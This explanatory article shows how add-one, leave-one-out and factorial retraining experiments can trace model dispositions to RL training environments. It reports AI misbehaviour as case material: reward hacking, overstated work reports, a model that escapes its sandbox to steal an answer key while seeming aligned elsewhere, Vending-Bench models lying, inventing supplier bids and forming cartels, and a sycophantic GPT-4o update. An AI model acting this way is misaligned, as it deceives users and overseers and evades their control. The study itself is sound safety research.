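# Which training environment caused it? Add-one, leave-one-out and factorial experiments on reinforcement learning mixes

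## What is a disposition, and how could a training environment instil it?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and they usually train on many kinds of task at once. The trained model shows tendencies that extend well beyond those tasks. For example, it may be candid about its mistakes, or it may cheat when it can. A disposition is a tendency like these to behave in a certain way across situations. Researchers can seldom tell from a task's description which dispositions it will produce, so to find out where one came from, they have to run experiments in which they train the model again on a different selection of tasks and see whether the disposition changes.

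### A training run on a mix

In this field, an environment is a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the rule that scores its attempts. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a typical one. The tasks come from real bugs that programmers have reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model can read and edit files and run commands, and its reward depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

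The mix is the set of environments in one training run, with their proportions. MiMo's mix covers code debugging, terminal operations, web development and general tool use. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger pool of 200 environments for training agents (models that act over many steps) to work from images as well as text.

Within a run the same cycle repeats many times. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out a popular version called GRPO. For each task the model produces a group of complete attempts, known as rollouts, and the scoring rule gives each rollout a number R. The algorithm then compares each rollout with the others in its group:

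advantage = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Suppose the group has eight rollouts, the number sampled per task in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Three pass the unit tests and score 1, and the other five fail and score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the passing rollouts more probable and those in the failing ones less probable. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the adjustment. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. A run is one complete training of a model on one mix, from one random seed.

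If all eight rollouts score the same, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The model therefore learns almost nothing from an environment it always fails. Liu and colleagues had this problem with SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Their model's score stayed near zero even after extensive training, so they had to show it expert demonstrations first.

Every action in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the three passing rollouts passed by altering the tests, then falsely claimed to have fixed the fault, both the alteration and the claim would receive +1.29, the same as honest work, because the scoring rule checks only whether the tests pass. Over thousands of tasks, the model might learn to alter tests, to claim success regardless, or something more general, such as doing whatever raises the score, and the formula doesn't determine which.

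Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, and an environment whose scoring allows this is hackable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The company attributed the habit to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which would have been hard to predict from the reward's purpose.

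The notes to the reviewer were relatively easy to trace because their wording pointed to their origin. A habit of claiming unearned success would give no such clue, since almost any hackable environment could have produced it, and there may be many of those. During a freeze on changes that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In a later account of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. That policy is sensible, but it requires identifying those environments.

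Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on something narrow. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. It learned by imitating fixed texts, without rollouts or scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, and the same code produced no comparable effect. Reading the code alone would therefore not have revealed which dataset was harmful.

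### Measuring a disposition

To compare models, an experimenter has to turn a disposition into a rate or score on tests outside training, such as the share of test episodes in which a model misreports its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) defines unfaithful reporting as "false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results". It draws on cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error, and 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. This figure covers only known misreports, so finding how often agents misreport would require counting the honest episodes as well.

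*Truthgate* (2026), a very small pilot, shows one way to do the count. It gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, repositories with a faulty function and a test that contradicted the others, so no honest solution could pass them all. The host machine logged every file the agent wrote and re-ran the original tests. An episode counted as a misreport if the agent submitted "done" despite having evidence that it had failed, and hid this in its report. This happened in 0 of 36 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

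The pilot also varied the prompt. In 12 episodes, the prompt put the tests off-limits and asked the agent to say so if they could not all pass, and the agent admitted the failure in all 12 reports. In another 12 episodes, without that request and with higher stakes in half of them, the agent submitted "done" anyway in four, though it disclosed the problem. Twelve episodes are too few to support firm conclusions, but they illustrate why a rate means little without its evaluation context, which is the kind of situation in which the test takes place, such as a chat or agentic work with tools.

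A model's behaviour can differ greatly between contexts. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, the sealed computer it was supposed to work in, and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. In tests that had no clear grader, or where misbehaviour could not earn reward, it appeared aligned. An experimenter who ran only those tests would have concluded that the 80 environments did no harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions about its own results that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

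### Why the training record does not reveal the cause

Searching the record of a finished run for the cause would take much less compute. Data attribution methods estimate how a model trained on a fixed dataset would have differed without a given example. Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption of a fixed dataset, because the model generates its own training text. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency, because earlier experience drives the updates and the updated model produces the next experience. One training occurrence can therefore influence many later rounds, as *RL-IF* (2026) also stresses.

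Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, makes the difficulty precise with a two-step example. A learner chooses between two options, receives a reward, updates, and chooses again. One way to measure how much the first reward mattered to the final result is to cancel the first update and keep the second round exactly as it happened, which Rege calls replay. Another is to cancel the first update and rerun the second round, in which the learner may pick the other option, receive a different reward and learn something else. The two approaches agree when the dataset is fixed, but when the learner generates its own data they can disagree even in sign, so that an observation that looks helpful in replay was actually harmful.

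Rege also proves that replay cannot in general recover the second answer, even if the analyst knows the replay result for every possible continuation. It can in some cases, such as when the learner influences its future data only through choices whose probabilities are known. The proof gives a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from logs alone, but it concerns idealised learners with a finite number of rounds, so it doesn't establish how big the gap is for a language model.

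Retraining from the start without an environment avoids the problem, because the model writes new rollouts throughout and the comparison includes any effect the removal has on them. Hu and colleagues rule out retraining because it takes too much compute, but they want to trace behaviour to individual records, and a run has an enormous number of those. It has far fewer environments, so retraining is conceivable at that level, though it still takes a lot of compute.

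### Notation, and the number of possible mixes

Let S be the set of environments used in training, and let f(S) be the rate of a behaviour in a stated evaluation context after training on S. If f measures misreporting in agentic coding, then f({A, B}) = 0.12 means that a model trained on environments A and B misreports in 12% of test episodes. The baseline f(∅) is the rate when training includes none of the environments under study. Misreporting in chat would be a different f.

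Runs from different seeds produce somewhat different models, so f(S) should be read as an average over runs, which a single run only estimates. S lists the environments but not their proportions, so an experimenter also needs a rule for setting those.

Ideally, we would know f(S) for every mix S. Each environment is either present or absent, so k environments give 2^k mixes. Three environments give eight: ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Ten give 1,024. The 80 hackable environments of Qi and colleagues would give about 10^24, and the 200 of Zhu and colleagues about 10^60. Measuring each value takes at least one run, and Liu and colleagues describe the training cycle as intensive in both compute and time. An experimenter can therefore test only a small selection of mixes and has to guess f(S) for the rest.

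How good the guesses are depends mostly on whether the environments' effects are additive. If each environment changed the rate by a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the mix, k + 1 well-chosen values would determine all the others. Ten environments would then require 11 values instead of 1,024. If an environment's effect depends on which others are in the mix, a small selection can miss the combination that matters.

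### Two ways of leaving an environment out

Researchers use the phrase "leave one environment out" for two different experiments. In the one that bears on the origin of dispositions, they remove an environment from training to see what it caused. In the other, they keep an environment out of training and test on it later to see whether skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Liu and colleagues did the second. They used four text environments, WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on one environment at a time and tested them on the others, with three seeds per experiment. Training on Sokoban raised success at Sokoban by 36.0 percentage points, from 12.5%, but lowered success at WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. In the notation above, with f as the success rate at WebShop,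 f(∅) = 0.344 and f({Sokoban}) = 0.150. Part of that fall may be the loss of a recent and shallow skill, since the starting model had reached 34.4% through a short preliminary training on WebShop itself. Xi and colleagues found a milder gap between the training environment and the others. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 65.44 points at ALFWorld after training there, and 3.13 points on average in four other environments.

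These results measure capability and don't directly measure honesty or cheating. They also don't show what WebShop would contribute to a training mix, because the Sokoban experiment used it only as a test. Measuring that contribution would require training one model on all four environments and another on the three other than WebShop, then comparing the two models in the same evaluation context.

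## What do adding one environment and removing one environment measure?

Retraining without WebShop would show what WebShop adds to a model that also learns from Sokoban, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Training a model only on WebShop would give a second measure, and the two could easily differ. Household chores in ALFWorld might already teach a model some of what it would learn from online shopping, in which case WebShop would seem less useful in the full mix than it does alone. The two measures can also differ for a model's dispositions, and the difference then affects which environments a developer blames for them.

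### The two formulas

Take k environments under study, and let i be one of them. Its add-one effect is

add-one effect of i = f({i}) − f(∅)

and its leave-one-out effect is

leave-one-out effect of i = f(all) − f(all but i)

where "all" is the mix that contains all k. Each formula subtracts a rate without i from a rate with i, so a positive result means that i raised the rate of the behaviour. What differs is the background. In the add-one formula the other k − 1 environments are absent from both mixes, and in the leave-one-out formula they are present in both.

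The baseline ∅ can be a model that has already had any amount of other training. A developer who wants to vet five new environments could treat the current training recipe as ∅ and add each environment to it separately.

An experimenter can find every environment's add-one effect by training on k + 1 mixes, which are ∅ and each environment alone. The leave-one-out effects also take k + 1 mixes, which are the full mix and the k mixes that each lack one environment. For ten environments, that is 11 mixes per design, or 22 for both, out of the 1,024 possible. The add-one runs may take less compute if each covers only one environment's tasks, whereas a leave-one-out run is nearly as large as the full run.

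Suppose a developer finds that a finished model misreports its work, and suspects environment A. The add-one effect shows whether A alone would produce misreporting. The leave-one-out effect shows whether the model would misreport less, or not at all, without A. The leave-one-out effect is the relevant number for deciding what to delete from an existing mix, because it is the change that the deletion would make. The add-one effect is probably the better guide to whether A is safe to use in some other, smaller mix, though it is still measured against one particular background.

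If effects are additive, an environment's add-one and leave-one-out effects are equal. Say the rate of misreporting is 2% at baseline, A always adds 3 percentage points, B always adds 5, and C adds nothing. A model trained on the full mix then misreports 10% of the time. A model trained on A alone misreports 5% of the time, so A's add-one effect is 5 − 2 = 3 points. A model trained on B and C misreports 7% of the time, so A's leave-one-out effect is 10 − 7 = 3 points. The two effects match because each subtraction cancels everything except A's contribution.

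Without additivity, nothing guarantees that the two will match. With only two environments, the gap between A's two effects is

[f({A, B}) − f({B})] − [f({A}) − f(∅)]

which is the amount by which the presence of B changes the effect of A. It is zero exactly when the effects of A and B add. With three or more environments, the two measures can also match by coincidence. Imagine a behaviour with a rate of 0% at baseline, 10% after training on any one of three environments, 30% after any two and 40% after all three. Every add-one effect is 10 points, and so is every leave-one-out effect (40 − 30), yet two environments together do more than twice what one does.

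An experimenter who has all the add-one effects can test whether they are additive by training only one more model, on the full mix, and comparing the sum of the effects with f(all) − f(∅). In the example, the sum is 30 points and the actual rise is 40, so the effects can't be additive. A match would be weaker evidence for additivity, since positive and negative departures from it could cancel.

### When either is enough, and when both are necessary

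The two designs can fail in opposite ways. Consider two invented cases, in which f is again the rate of misreporting in agentic coding.

In one case, A and B are both coding environments whose tests the model can alter. Training on either teaches the model to claim success it hasn't earned, and adding the other has no further effect. In the other case, A teaches the model to alter tests, and B is a report-writing environment whose scoring favours confident summaries. The model alters the tests and then hides it only if it has learned both habits.

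| | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| f(∅) | 2% | 2% |
| f({A}) | 20% | 2% |
| f({B}) | 20% | 2% |
| f({A, B}) | 20% | 20% |
| Add-one effect of A, and of B | +18 points | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A, and of B | 0 | +18 points |

When either environment alone is enough to produce the behavior, both leave-one-out effects are zero. A developer who ran only leave-one-out experiments would conclude that neither A nor B was responsible, although removing both would cut the rate from 20% to 2%. Removing them one after the other would also mislead the developer. If A is removed first, the rate doesn't change until B is removed too, when it drops by 18 points, so B appears to be the only cause. Removing B first would make A appear to be the only cause.

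A large production mix may well contain many environments with the same flaw. If twenty hackable environments all reinforced the same habit, removing any one would leave nineteen that still reinforced it, so all twenty leave-one-out effects would be close to zero.

When both environments are necessary, the add-one effects are zero instead. A developer who vets each new environment alone would approve both A and B, then find a rate of 20% in the model trained on both. Leave-one-out works well here because it gives +18 points for each environment, and the developer can fix the problem by deleting whichever one contributes less to the model's skills.

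Neither add-one nor leave-one-out effects can be read as shares of the total rise. When either environment alone is enough to cause the 18-point rise, the add-one effects sum to 36 points. When both are necessary, the leave-one-out effects sum to 36. Dividing the rise in proportion to these effects would give each environment half in both cases, which hides the fact that removing one environment solves the problem when both are necessary, while both must be removed when either is enough.

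Running both designs helps, but it can still miss an environment that matters. Suppose a mix has ten environments, and misreporting rises from 2% to 20% if C is present, or if A and B are both present. Adding A alone has no effect, so its add-one effect is zero. Its leave-one-out effect is also zero, because C still causes misreporting when A is removed from the full mix. The same is true of B. After training the 22 mixes that the two designs require, the developer knows that C is enough to cause the problem and that removing C doesn't fix it, but doesn't know which of the other nine environments are involved. A second leave-one-out round on those nine would identify A and B, but would require training nine more mixes. A factorial design, which trains on many combinations, is a more systematic way to look for such pairs.

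### Removing business training from Claude

Anthropic has described one case where it removed training from a commercial model because of a disposition. Some of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance.

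In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company explains that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, had training that focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as suppliers who try to cheat it. Anthropic discovered that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench, but scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals. Anthropic reports the final balances at two effort levels, which control how much the model reasons:

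| | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992.34 | $5,787.43 |

Opus 4.8 finished with 73% less money at Max effort and 27% less at High. An environment has a separate effect on each behaviour measured, and here one block of training seems to have contributed to both business skill and dishonesty. A developer who removes an environment to reduce dishonesty therefore also has to measure what else the model loses. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business capabilities while keeping behaviour ethical.

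Reading the table as a leave-one-out effect, with the balance as f, would require two models that differ only in the business training. The two released models differ in more than that. Opus 4.8 also improved at software engineering, tool use and knowledge work, so other parts of its training presumably changed as well.

The card doesn't publish the experiment behind the finding about dishonesty. It omits the rates of dishonesty with and without the training, the number of runs, and whether Anthropic added the training to a baseline or removed it from a full mix. Anthropic writes that it investigates how different training environments affect alignment, so it may have made a controlled comparison internally. The design would matter for the decision to delete the business training, because a large add-one effect would show that the training can produce dishonesty, but deleting it would have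 achieved little if other environments produced dishonesty too.

Andon Labs published its own account, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), on the day of the release. It reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. These failures match the training that Anthropic removed. Other failures, such as leaving the machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy document about 100 times per run, match it less obviously.

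The effort levels also suggest a second cause, which is memory loss. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 at Max effort used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates while working through a problem) as either Opus 4.8 at High or Opus 4.7 at Max. When a model reaches the limit on how much text it can hold at once, it has to compress its history into a summary. Opus 4.8 at Max did so more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. If so, much of the 73% drop at Max effort reflects how the model used its memory, and the 27% drop at High is a better rough estimate of the lost business skill, though it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models.

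Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, such as lying about having paid refunds, that it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The remaining collusion must come from something other than the deleted training, whether another environment, an earlier stage of training or the test itself. Andon Labs judged from the model's written reasoning that Opus 4.8 refused to collude mostly because it might be caught. A drop in the rate of a behaviour may therefore overstate how much the underlying disposition has changed.

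Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, business skills and robustness against adversaries, so the published results can't separate their effects. The model may have learned to lie from practice against dishonest agents, from the business tasks, or from the combination. Treating several environments as one unit requires fewer runs but measures only the effect of the whole group.

Results from a later model suggest that dishonesty and business skill don't always go together. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison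 is only suggestive. Yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level. Its best balance was $5,680.26, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, slightly below Opus 4.8's best.

Claude Opus 5 then combined high profits with dishonesty again. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. These comparisons between released models can't show which environments were responsible, but they make it risky to assume that a fall in profits and a fall in dishonesty have the same cause just because they happened together.

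### Changes that looked good separately

The opposite problem, in which changes pass their separate tests but the combined model misbehaves, may have occurred at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

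OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

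Of these changes, the closest to a new environment was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which altered the rule for scoring the model's attempts. Fresher data changes what the model learns from, and memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The arithmetic of adding and removing applies to any component of training, but this case is only indirect evidence about mixes of environments.

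OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. An invented example shows how testing each change separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one, and training favours whichever scores higher. The candid reply starts 3 points ahead, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.25 points. The candid reply still leads by 1.75 points after any one change and by 0.5 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.75, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

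In this example, every add-one test would show no effect, while every leave-one-out test would show a large one, because removing any one of the changes makes the candid reply score highest again. The shifts in reward are additive, but the resulting behaviour isn't, since it depends on which reply scores higher.

The same history could also have arisen without such a tipping point. Suppose three changes each raise the rate of sycophantic replies by 3 percentage points from a baseline of 10%, and the effects add. With 200 test conversations per model, chance typically moves the difference between two models by about 3 points, so each change would look harmless. The combined rise of 9 points would be much easier to see. Changes can therefore pass separately and fail together without interacting, if the separate tests are too small to detect each effect.

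A more basic limitation was that none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the combined model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI therefore missed the problem even when it tested the full combination, where a joint effect was most likely to show. One of the changes might have had a large effect on sycophancy alone, and OpenAI could still have judged it beneficial on the measures it was using. The post-mortem gives no sycophancy rates for the separate changes, so we can't tell from it whether the problem came from one change or from the combination.

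OpenAI fixed the problem by returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which removed all of the changes at once. This was quick, and OpenAI didn't need to know which change was at fault. To find out whether dropping the user ratings would have been enough, it would have had to retrain the update with only them removed and measure sycophancy again. OpenAI reported no such run in its post-mortem.

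## How does a factorial design reveal interactions, and what do fewer runs cost?

If OpenAI had retrained the GPT-4o update without the user ratings, it would have measured one leave-one-out effect. It would not have learned whether the ratings were harmful alone or only in combination with the other changes, because that requires testing other mixes. A factorial design includes those mixes and lets the experimenter compare averages over many mixes instead of single pairs of models. The method comes from agricultural and industrial research, where experimenters also had many possible causes and expensive trials.

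### The full design

A full factorial design on k environments trains a model on all 2^k mixes. The main effect of environment i is the average change when i joins the mix, taken over every selection S of the other environments:

main effect of i = average over S of [f(S with i) − f(S)]

There are 2^(k−1) such selections. When S is empty, the difference in brackets is the add-one effect, and when S contains all the others, it is the leave-one-out effect. The main effect is the average of this difference over all the selections, weighted equally. Other weightings are possible, such as the one in Shapley values.

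The gap between A's add-one and leave-one-out effects in a mix of two was an interaction, the amount by which one environment changes the effect of another. On any background S that contains neither i nor j, it is

interaction of i and j = [f(S with i and j) − f(S with j)] − [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Swapping i and j gives the same number. With more than two environments, the interaction may vary with the background S, so a factorial analysis defines the two-way interaction as the average over all S. The three-way interaction of i, j and l is how much the interaction of i and j changes when l is present.

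In both invented cases of misreporting, the main effects of A and B are +9 points each, but the interaction is −18 points when either environment alone is enough to raise the rate from 2% to 20%, and +18 points when both are necessary. A developer who has all four rates can therefore tell whether to remove one environment or both.

A factorial design also uses its runs efficiently, because every run contributes to every estimate. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gives the variance of a main effect as 4σ²/N, where N is the number of runs and σ² is the variance between repeat runs of the same mix. With three environments and eight runs, that is σ²/2. An add-one effect computed from two single runs has a variance of 2σ², four times as much. To match the factorial design's precision, the experimenter would have to run each of the four add-one mixes four times,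 for a total of 16 runs. A two-way interaction, as defined above, is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of a main effect.

### Math, puzzles and code

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all eight combinations of three kinds of reinforcement learning tasks: math problems (M), logic puzzles (P) and programming (C, for code). Each model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, and was tested on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The outcome f is therefore a capability and doesn't directly measure honesty or cheating, but the arithmetic would be the same for a disposition.

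| Mix | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | Average code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.12 | 64.80 | 67.46 |
| M | 66.46 | 62.00 | 64.23 |
| P | 78.70 | 64.00 | 71.35 |
| C | 80.49 | 67.40 | 73.95 |
| M, P | 25.00 | 64.80 | 44.90 |
| M, C | 82.32 | 67.80 | 75.06 |
| P, C | 84.15 | 65.60 | 74.88 |
| M, P, C | 78.66 | 68.60 | 73.63 |

Four pairs of mixes differ only in whether they include code, and each pair gives its own answer to how much code training helps:

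| Background | Without code | With code | Effect of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.46 | 73.95 | +6.49 |
| M | 64.23 | 75.06 | +10.83 |
| P | 71.35 | 74.88 | +3.53 |
| M, P | 44.90 | 73.63 | +28.73 |

The add-one effect of code is +6.49 and its leave-one-out effect is +28.73. The main effect is the average of code's four effects, +12.40, which is close to only one of them, +10.83.

The large leave-one-out effect comes from the poor result for math and puzzles together. Math alone lowered the code score by 3.23 points and puzzles alone raised it by 3.89, so if the effects were additive, the model trained on both would have scored 67.46 − 3.23 + 3.89 = 68.12. It scored 44.90, which makes the interaction −23.22 points. With code in the mix, the same calculation gives 75.99 and the model scored 73.63, an interaction of −2.36. The two interactions average −12.79. The three-way interaction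 is −2.36 − (−23.22) = +20.86, so code training removed nearly all of the harm that math and puzzles did together.

| | As defined above | On Box and Hunter's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of M | −7.46 | −7.46 |
| Main effect of P | −3.99 | −3.99 |
| Main effect of C | +12.40 | +12.40 |
| M-by-P interaction | −12.79 | −6.40 |
| M-by-C interaction | +14.77 | +7.39 |
| P-by-C interaction | +7.47 | +3.74 |
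| M-by-P-by-C interaction | +20.86 | +5.22 |

Box and Hunter compute every effect as the mean of one half of the runs minus the mean of the other half. This halves a two-way interaction and quarters a three-way one. All seven effects then have the same standard error, so their sizes are comparable.

Li and colleagues also tested the same eight models on ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic-grid puzzles, where the pattern was different. The untrained model scored 0.27%, probably in part because the test requires answers in a strict format. Training on code alone raised the score to 31.24%, and training on puzzles alone raised it to 34.66%. But adding code to math and puzzles raised it only from 30.99% to 31.31%. Code therefore has a large add-one effect and almost no leave-one-out effect here, much as in the invented case where either environment is enough.

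### How solid is the interaction?

An interaction of −23 points is too large to come from the limited number of test questions alone. HumanEval has 164 problems and MBPP has 500, so chance variation in the answers would typically move this combination of four scores by about 4 points. There are other reasons to doubt the interaction, though.

The fall is entirely on HumanEval, where the model trained on math and puzzles solved 25.00% of the problems. On MBPP it scored 64.80%, the same as the untrained model, whereas a model that had lost the ability to program should have done badly on both. Computed separately for each benchmark, the interaction between math and puzzles without code in the mix is −50.04 points on HumanEval and +3.60 on MBPP.

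The prompts differ in a way that could explain this. The HumanEval prompt has an instruction to put the answer between special answer tags but no worked examples. The MBPP prompt has three worked examples and no mention of the tags. A model trained to put equations and lists of names between answer tags might stop putting usable code there, and the grader would then mark it wrong even if it had solved the problem. Li and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the other direction, since the code-trained model's outputs on other tasks were often inconsistent in format, which made the answers hard to extract. They also tested a model trained only on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and changing only the template around the test question moved its MBPP score from 3.00% to 64.40%.

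Li and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting and to differences in structure and language between code and the other tasks. They report that HumanEval performance rose slightly during the math-and-puzzle run and then declined sharply. This pattern is compatible with either lost skill or a drifting answer format. Rescoring the saved answers with a grader that searches the whole reply for code would help distinguish the two. Tests of dispositions carry the same risk, because a grader that checks for a report only in a certain place may count its absence there as dishonesty.

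A second problem is that math never varied alone. Whenever a mix included math, Li and colleagues switched to the training settings they had chosen for math:

| Setting | Mixes with math | Code alone | Puzzles alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum response length (tokens) | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Passes through the data | 12 | 15 | 25 |

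The main effect of math, and every interaction that involves math, therefore includes the effect of the settings, and no calculation on these eight scores can separate the two. The four mixes that contain math can still be compared with each other, because they all used the same settings. Among them, adding puzzles lowered the code score by 19.33 points when the mix had no code and by 1.43 points when it did. The difference of 17.90 points is an interaction between puzzles and code that a change of settings can't have caused.

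This comparison also avoids using the baseline, the untrained model. Every other mix went through reinforcement learning, so each add-one effect includes the effects any reinforcement learning would have, such as teaching the model to follow the answer template.

Li and colleagues mention no repeat runs or random seeds, so each trained mix appears to rest on a single run. Almost all the evidence of interaction comes from one run, the math-and-puzzle mix. If that model had scored the predicted 68.12, the main effect of code would have been +6.59, and no average two-way interaction would have exceeded 4.2 points in size. Retraining that one mix and using a second grader for HumanEval would take the least work of any way to check the finding.

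### Training on half of the mixes

A fractional factorial design trains on only a carefully chosen subset of the full set of mixes. We can use the published scores to see what Li and colleagues would have concluded from only four of their eight mixes.

One natural choice is the odd half, the mixes with one or three kinds of training: {M}, {P}, {C} and {M, P, C}. It is well balanced. Each kind of training is present in two mixes and absent from two, and for any two kinds, each of the four combinations occurs once. The estimated effect of code is the mean score with code minus the mean score without it:

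(73.95 + 73.63)/2 − (64.23 + 71.35)/2 = 6.00

The even half contains the mixes with none or two: ∅, {M, P}, {M, C} and {P, C}. It gives

(75.06 + 74.88)/2 − (67.46 + 44.90)/2 = 18.79

All eight mixes together gave an estimate of 12.40 for the effect of code. The two halves disagree because, in each, whether a mix contains code depends on how it combines math and puzzles. In the odd half, mixes with code contain both math and puzzles or neither, while mixes without code contain exactly one. Comparing them measures the effect of code plus half of the M-by-P interaction, which is 12.40 − 6.40 = 6.00. The even half reverses this pattern, so the interaction has the opposite sign and the result is 12.40 + 6.40 = 18.80, which matches that half's estimate apart from rounding.

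This merging of two effects into one estimate is called aliasing. It also combines the effect of math with the P-by-C interaction, and the effect of puzzles with the M-by-C interaction. For puzzles, switching halves reverses the conclusion. The odd half suggests that puzzles raise the code score by 3.40 points, whereas the even half suggests that they lower it by 11.37 points.

An experimenter who ran only the odd half would have had no reason to suspect any of this. The estimates would have been −3.72 for math, +3.40 for puzzles and +6.00 for code, all modest. With the mean, that makes four estimates from four scores, so they fit the data exactly and leave no error to warn of a problem. They also predict a score of 67.6 for math and puzzles together, which is almost 23 points too high.

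Running the even half afterwards would have separated the main effect of code from the M-by-P interaction. The average of the two halves' estimates for code is the main effect, 12.40, and half of their difference is 6.40, the size of the interaction on Box and Hunter's scale. Box and Hunter recommend fractions partly because an experimenter can look at the results of one and choose the next to resolve whatever is still ambiguous. This works best when the first results look ambiguous. A developer about to use a mix that the fraction left out should probably train and test that mix even if they look clear.

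### What eight environments require

With more environments, the experimenter has some choice about which effects merge. Box and Hunter grade designs by their resolution. In a resolution III design, main effects merge with two-way interactions, as in the half fractions above. In a resolution IV design, main effects merge only with interactions of three or more environments, but two-way interactions merge with one another. In a resolution V design, two-way interactions also merge only with interactions of three or more environments.

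For eight environments, 16 runs are enough for a resolution IV design, according to *Available 2 level factorial designs*, a reference table from the statistics software maker Minitab. Those runs yield 16 estimates. One is the overall mean and eight are main effects, which leaves seven for the 28 pairs of environments, so each of the seven combines the interactions of four pairs. Doubling the runs to 32 still gives only resolution IV, because resolution V requires 37 estimates (the mean, eight main effects and 28 two-way interactions) and 32 runs yield only 32.

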